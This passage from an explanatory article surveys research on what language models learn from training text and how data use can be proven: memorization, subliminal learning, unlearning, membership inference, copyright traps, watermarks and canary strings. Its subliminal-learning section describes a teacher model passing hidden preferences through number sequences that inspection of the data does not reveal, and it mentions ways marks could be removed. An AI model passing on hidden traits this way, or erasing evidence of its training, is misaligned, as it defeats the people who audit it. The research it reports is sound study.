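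Apertus may also have learned something from the passages it couldn't recite. With greedy decoding, the larger model tended to repeat itself, but less so when it continued passages it had seen more often. Distinct tokens made up 23% of its output for unseen passages and 31% for those seen 128 times, compared with 54% in the real text. The difference between unseen and often-seen passages almost disappeared with random sampling, and it doesn't show whether the model had learned the passages' content.

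*Positional Fragility in LLMs* gives a clearer example with a different method, which moves sensitive text away from the start of the model's context window. For a model with 8 billion weights, the similarity score between its output and a passage was about 0.18 whether it had seen the passage once or 256 times. But its perplexity on the passages fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.5 after 256, so the typical probability it gave each correct token rose from about 1% to 28%. The model had learned a lot about the passages' wording, even though its output resembled them no more than unrelated text would.

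### Learning about events that never happened

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) used invented facts to test what models learn from a text, as Akyürek and colleagues did. GPT-4o made up 100 events and wrote documents about them in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. It also wrote questions about the documents, and the tests used only those it could not answer without seeing the relevant document.

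They then continued training several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. The mixture didn't include the questions.

The models' accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the questions rose within 500 training steps. By then they had seen each document fewer than five times, and even the best models were far from able to recite the last 50 tokens of every document. Larger models improved more. A control model trained only on the web text didn't improve, so the invented documents must have caused the gains.

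The researchers also trained a model on the structured outlines that GPT-4o had used to write the documents. It soon predicted the outlines almost perfectly, yet it improved least on the questions. A model can therefore memorize a text without becoming much better at using its facts.

However, accuracy also rose, though slightly less, on questions about events the researchers had left out of training. Unless the invented events overlapped more than intended, the model can't have learned those facts from the documents. It may have learned what GPT-4o's inventions tend to be like, which would help it pick the most likely answer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models learned some mixture of particular facts and general patterns, and that their results can't separate the two.

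### Can a model learn a preference from numbers?

The texts in these experiments at least contained what the models learned. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated one of the experiments:

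1. Instruct a model to love a certain animal, such as pandas. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue thousands of sequences of numbers between 0 and 999.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on these sequences. This is the student.
5. Train a control student on numbers from a copy that never received the instruction.
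6. Ask both students for their favorite animal.

The students of Qwen 2.5 7B named some of the animals much more often than the control student did. The effect was even larger for some politicians. The control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student whose teacher had been told to love Trump named him in about 78%.

Looking at the numbers would not have revealed the preference. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell sequences by the teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The numbers must contain some information about the preference, since the student had no other way to learn it, but finding it might take a more powerful classifier.

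The effect is far from universal. Qwen student models became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B. It was also weaker when the teachers produced chess moves instead of numbers.

Other experiments have found the effect in ordinary text, with similarly uneven results. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new tasks it tested. When the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased texts, and filters removed paraphrases that hinted at its favorite animal. Two of five preferences still transferred strongly, two weakly, and one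 not detectably.

The effect may depend heavily on the type of training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it disappeared when training adjusted all of the student's weights. It occurred with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and was strongest when that set was intermediate in size. It also depended on using similar prompts in training and testing. Van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results don't contradict these findings.

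Cloud and colleagues also did not observe subliminal learning when the teacher and student started from different models. This is normally the case when a developer trains its own model on a competitor's output, so subliminal learning is unlikely to explain much of what that model picks up. The risk is greater when a company uses one version of its model to generate training data for another. In that case, checking the data for visible signs of an unwanted trait may not be enough.

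### Does unlearning remove the information?

Unlearning is training that aims to make a finished model forget particular data. A simple method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the chosen text less well.

Chen and colleagues compared ParaPO with gradient ascent on a set of books. Gradient ascent cut recitation of those books from 15.6% to 0.4%, but copying in creative writing hardly changed. The book test used only the original wording as prompts, so it can't show that the information was gone. In the experiments on GPT-Neo and Stable Diffusion described earlier, varied prompts or adjusted embeddings brought back much of what researchers had apparently removed.

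Models can also stop giving a fact because of later training, even if nobody is trying to make them forget it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact after another and tracked how probable the model found a sentence stating each fact:

share retained = (current log-probability − original) / (log-probability just after teaching − original)

The model seemed to have completely forgotten some facts, since it no longer answered any of the test questions about them correctly. Yet when it had learned these facts from repeated statements, it retained about 69% of the increase in log-probability. If teaching had raised a sentence's log-probability from −20 to −10, retaining 69% of that increase would leave it at −13.1, and the sentence would still be about 1,000 times as probable as before the model learned it.

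In 54 failed cases, about 69% of the model's answers gave the newest fact it had learned instead of the one requested. This suggests that newer facts often displaced older ones in the answers without erasing them from the weights. But some of the retained probability could come from the general wording of the sentences. Comparing each sentence with a version that gives a wrong answer would help rule this out.

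This was ordinary forgetting, and deliberate unlearning might remove more. The best way to find out is to compare the unlearned model with a control model. If the unlearned model still predicts the text better than the control, some of the information probably remains. If it predicts the text much worse, the unlearning has gone too far, and the unusually low probability is a sign that the developer targeted that text.

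## What evidence can prove that particular data was used?

A model can learn from a text without reciting it, so an author may need another way to prove that a developer used the text. One common proposal is a membership inference test, which looks for signs that the model was trained on the text. The sign is usually a low loss, which means that the model gives the text's actual words a high probability. But *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a test shouldn't convince a judge unless the author can show that it rarely gives a positive result for models that weren't trained on the text.

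### What the false positive rate measures

Zhang and colleagues define this rate with a thought experiment. A developer who has collected the text flips a coin, then trains on everything if it lands heads, or deletes the text and trains on the rest if it lands tails.

false positive rate = P(test says "used" | the coin came up tails)

Measuring this directly would require training many control models, which outsiders can't do without the rest of the training data and the exact training procedure.

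Trying the test on other texts that the model can't have seen doesn't measure how often it would be wrong about the text in question. Suppose the test wrongly flags a certain novel as training data in half of all training runs that exclude it, but never wrongly flags any other novel. Trying the test on a thousand other unseen novels would reveal no mistakes, and nobody could discover the 50% error rate for this novel from a single finished model.

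### Comparing old texts with new ones

Researchers have often evaluated membership tests by comparing texts from before a model's training with texts from after it, so the two groups differ in age as well as membership. To find out how much this matters, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" tests that don't use a model.

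In the WikiMIA collection, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the non-members are pages from 2023 or later. At a false positive rate of 5%, a blind test that looked for the latest date in each text found 52.3% of the members. Another blind test learned which words were more common in each group and found 94.7%. The best published membership test, which did consult a model, found 43.2%.

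Blind tests won on all eight collections that Das and colleagues examined, including these:

| Collection | Measure | Best membership test | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Captioned pictures | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers one month apart | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

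The last collection was meant to remove the difference in age, but papers only a month apart still differed. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a tag from one conference's submissions.

Good scores on these collections are not evidence that membership tests get any information from the model, since a test could score as well by detecting a text's age. The results don't prove that the tests get no such information.

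Later work has reduced this problem but not eliminated it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only a model's output. The test gives the model the start of a text, samples many continuations and measures how much they overlap with the real one. The paper still uses WikiMIA, despite its known flaw, because few collections work for closed models. It also introduces a harder collection built from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. This keeps the topic the same, but the new versions can still mention newer events. The new versions may also keep sentences from the old ones, which would make the "non-members" partly members.

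Rezaei and Liu describe how an accused developer could attack such evidence in court. The developer would take the items that the test flagged, find or generate close lookalikes that the model can't have seen, and show the judge that the test flags those too. In their experiments, the false positive rate on lookalikes was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset.

### Why unpublished drafts don't solve the problem

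An author could instead compare how well the model predicts the published text with how well it predicts drafts that never left the author's computer. But the final version may be more polished than the drafts, and that alone might make it easier to predict.

Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, so the first book could just as easily have been about Leo Osborne. A developer removes every excerpt of the real book from the training data. The model will still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because it has trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles. Someone comparing the two versions would wrongly conclude that it had trained on the book.

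### Publishing one string out of a thousand

A random string avoids both problems, because no version is more polished than another and nobody writes fan pages about it. The method works like this:

1. Generate 1,000 random strings of the same kind, such as 20 random characters.
2. Pick one at random, and keep a dated record of the list and the choice.
3. Add the chosen string to the text before publishing it, for example in a part of the web page that crawlers read but visitors don't see.
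4. When a suspect model comes out, compute its loss on all 1,000 strings and rank them from lowest to highest.

A model that never saw the published string has no information about which one the author picked. Whatever order the model puts the strings in, the published one is equally likely to be in any position:

P(published string is in the top k) = k / 1,000

It therefore ranks first with probability 1 in 1,000, even if the model behaves oddly on some strings, because the randomness comes from the author's draw and not from the training run. This also means that nobody has to train a control model.

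The calculation assumes that the draw was random, that it affected nothing else in the training data, and that only one test was run. An author who marks 100 texts and reports only the best result has about a 10% chance of getting at least one first place by luck.

The 1 in 1,000 is the probability that the string would rank first if the developer hadn't used it, not the probability that the developer is innocent. If a string that was in training would rank first half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500. Someone who initially saw a 1% chance that the developer used the text should raise that estimate to about 83%. Adding more unpublished strings to the list can make the test stricter and requires only more computation.

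A first place also doesn't reveal whether the developer got the string from the author's page or from a copy of it.

### How often must a model see a mark?

The ranking test controls false positives, but a model may also fail to learn the mark. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tested this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), using a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. Their marks, called traps after the fictitious streets that mapmakers add to catch copyists, were passages of mostly machine-generated text, each inserted into one book up to 1,000 times.

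The researchers had also randomly included some unmarked books in the training data and left others out. Two existing membership tests, which had seemed to work well on other models, barely distinguished the two groups. Given one book from each group, they would have correctly identified the one used in training 51% to 52% of the time.

The next table shows how often the best test would pick the inserted trap over a similar passage that the model had never seen. Guessing would give 50%.

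| Length of trap | 10 repetitions | 100 repetitions | 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 51.5% | 52.4% | 55.7% |
| 50 tokens | 50.6% | 52.1% | 62.7% |
| 100 tokens | 55.2% | 63.9% | 74.8% |

Even the best result is too weak to prove much about a single book. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a trap with that result would rank first among 1,000 variants only about 2% of the time. A publisher could get much stronger evidence by putting a different trap in each of 100 books and testing them together, if the developer had used most of them.

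Larger models can learn marks from fewer repetitions. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on hashes that were already in its training data. Hashes are random-looking strings that a program computes from a file as a kind of fingerprint, and posts on programming forums often contain them. The paper compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on random strings of the same form.

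At a false positive rate of about 5%, the test could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than 90 times. Longer marks are easier to detect because a model's average loss varies less over many characters. One 128-character hash occurred only 12 times, yet BLOOM's loss on it was ten standard deviations below the average for random strings. Two other long hashes occurred often but were hard to detect because most of the repetitions were in a single document, so spreading a mark over many pages should make it easier to detect.

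BLOOM is over 100 times larger than the model in the traps experiment and was trained on about a tenth as much text, so the two results are compatible. Both tests need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal.

### Marks in the choice of words

An author or developer can also hide a mark in ordinary wording. In one common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list", such as a random quarter of the vocabulary. The program that writes the text slightly favors green tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count them. About 25% of the tokens will be green in unmarked text, and a higher share will be green in marked text.

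A model that trains on marked text picks up some of this preference, an effect that Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, call radioactivity. To detect it, they count the green tokens among N of the suspect model's predictions:

z = (green tokens − N/4) / √(N × 1/4 × 3/4)

If 25.5% of 225,000 tokens are green, the share is only half a percentage point above the expected 25%, but z is about 5.5, and an unmarked model would get a result this high less than once in 40 million tests.

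The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 1 model on 100,000 instructions and answers written by a Llama 2 model, and varied the share that was watermarked. The table gives the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the model had not trained on watermarked text. Detection was easier when the investigator had a record of the outputs the suspect might have used.

| Access to the suspect model | With a record of the outputs | Without a record |
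|---|---|---|
| Weights | Below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% watermarked | Below 10⁻⁵ with 5% watermarked |
| Generated text only | Below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% watermarked | Below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% watermarked |

Counting the wrong token combinations can also produce p-values this small. When the researchers prompted models with watermarked text and counted every distinct combination, they got p-values below 10⁻³⁰ even for models that had never trained on such text, because the test was detecting the watermark in the prompts. After they excluded combinations that appeared in the prompt, the average p-value was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

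If Claude's output had such a watermark, finding it in Kimi would be much better evidence of training on Claude's output than a shared style or Kimi giving the wrong name. It still wouldn't prove deliberate distillation. The experiment also covered only fine-tuning on about 14 million tokens, and the same amount of marked text would be far more diluted in training on trillions of tokens.

Authors can use this kind of watermark on their own writing. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) proposes having a language model rephrase a document several times, each time with a different key. The author publishes one version and keeps the others private. If a model consistently assigns higher probability to the published versions of many documents than to the private ones, it has probably trained on the published versions. The versions have the same meaning, and none contains a strange string that a filter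 could remove, but the author has to publish a machine's rewording.

### Removing and forging marks

Developers often remove repeated text from their training data, which can also remove marks. Meeus and colleagues think that most developers remove only duplicate documents, because searching for every repeated passage takes a lot of computation. If so, the researchers' traps would stay in place. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, which should survive even a search for repeated passages because the copies aren't identical, but it notes that a developer who is looking for traps could still remove them.

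Training on paraphrases would remove random strings and probably weaken watermarks in the wording. Sander and colleagues suggest this as a way to hide the evidence but didn't test it. They did test fine-tuning a marked model a second time on text written by people, which raised the typical p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The trace was weaker but still easy to detect. Since a mark can disappear in several ways, failing to find one is weak evidence that the developer didn't use the text.

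Marks can also support false accusations. A dishonest author could wait for a model to be released, look for a string that the model predicts unusually well, and claim to have chosen that string at random and published it. A dated record of the random choice prevents this. But a record doesn't help if someone else copies the mark onto unrelated pages, because a model could then learn the mark without training on the author's work.

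The biggest limitation is that authors have to add marks before they publish. For text that is already public, Zhang and colleagues accept long verbatim recitation as proof, but for most texts, no model recites them at length.

### The BIG-bench canary

BIG-bench is a large collection of test tasks for language models. Every task file contains the same long string of random-looking characters, called a canary. Developers were supposed to exclude any document that contained the canary, so that models wouldn't train on the answers.

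Several models have nevertheless reproduced the string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The string is far too long to guess, so a model that produces it without a web search must have trained on some document that contained it.

People often draw broader conclusions from a canary string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* took the BIG-bench canary as a sign that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. But the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation, and other benchmarks have included it in their own canaries. A model could learn it from such pages without seeing any BIG-bench questions.

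This explanation is especially plausible for Gemini. Google's Dave Orr confirmed that the company filters documents by looking for the text of the benchmarks, not the canary string. A blog post that contains the string but no test questions would pass this filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gemini would learn the string with probability 0.9 if the questions were in its training data and 0.8 if only the blog posts were. The likelihood ratio in favor of the questions having been in the training data would then be about 1.1.

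*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reasonably argues that Google's filter misses benchmarks the company didn't think to exclude. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that the filter is stronger than one based on canary strings, because it catches test questions on pages without the string. The commenter would still have preferred to use both.

Evidence about the questions themselves is more convincing. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a test in which the base version of GPT-4 perfectly recalled large portions of the code for several of 19 tasks. The model couldn't have learned that code from a blog post that merely mentions BIG-bench.

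Even without a canary, a benchmark's creators can test whether a model was trained on their questions. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes a method that relies on models' tendency to memorize the order of examples in a dataset. If the creators shuffled the questions at random before publishing them, every other order was equally likely. A model that assigns a higher probability to the published order than to nearly all others has therefore probably trained on the file. A blog post about the benchmark might quote a canary but wouldn't list all the questions in order, so this test gives better evidence that the model saw the questions themselves.

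### What owners, researchers and developers can establish

How much anyone can prove depends mainly on their access to the model and its training data.

| Who | Usual access | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Outputs, and the chance to mark text before publication | That a model trained on some copy of a marked text |
| Outside researcher | Outputs, and for some models the weights or training data | Whether a weak mark is present, or whether public training data contains a text |
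| Developer | Outputs, weights and training data | Which documents contain a text, and how a model behaves without them |

For models with public training data, searching that data can replace the statistical tests. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, searched open training datasets for benchmark questions. One open model, OLMo 2 1B, scored 4.3 points higher on questions that appeared word for word in its training data. This doesn't prove that the copies caused the difference, since questions that people repost may be easier. The report also notes that nobody can check closed models this way.

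*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes how outside researchers use prompts, word probabilities and the order of questions to estimate whether a closed model was trained on a benchmark. The developer could find out by searching the training data, but outsiders would have to trust its report unless a court gave their experts access to the data, as happened in the newspapers' case against OpenAI.

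Even a complete search wouldn't show what the model learned from a text. A control model trained without that text could show this, but for a large commercial model, only the developer can realistically train one.
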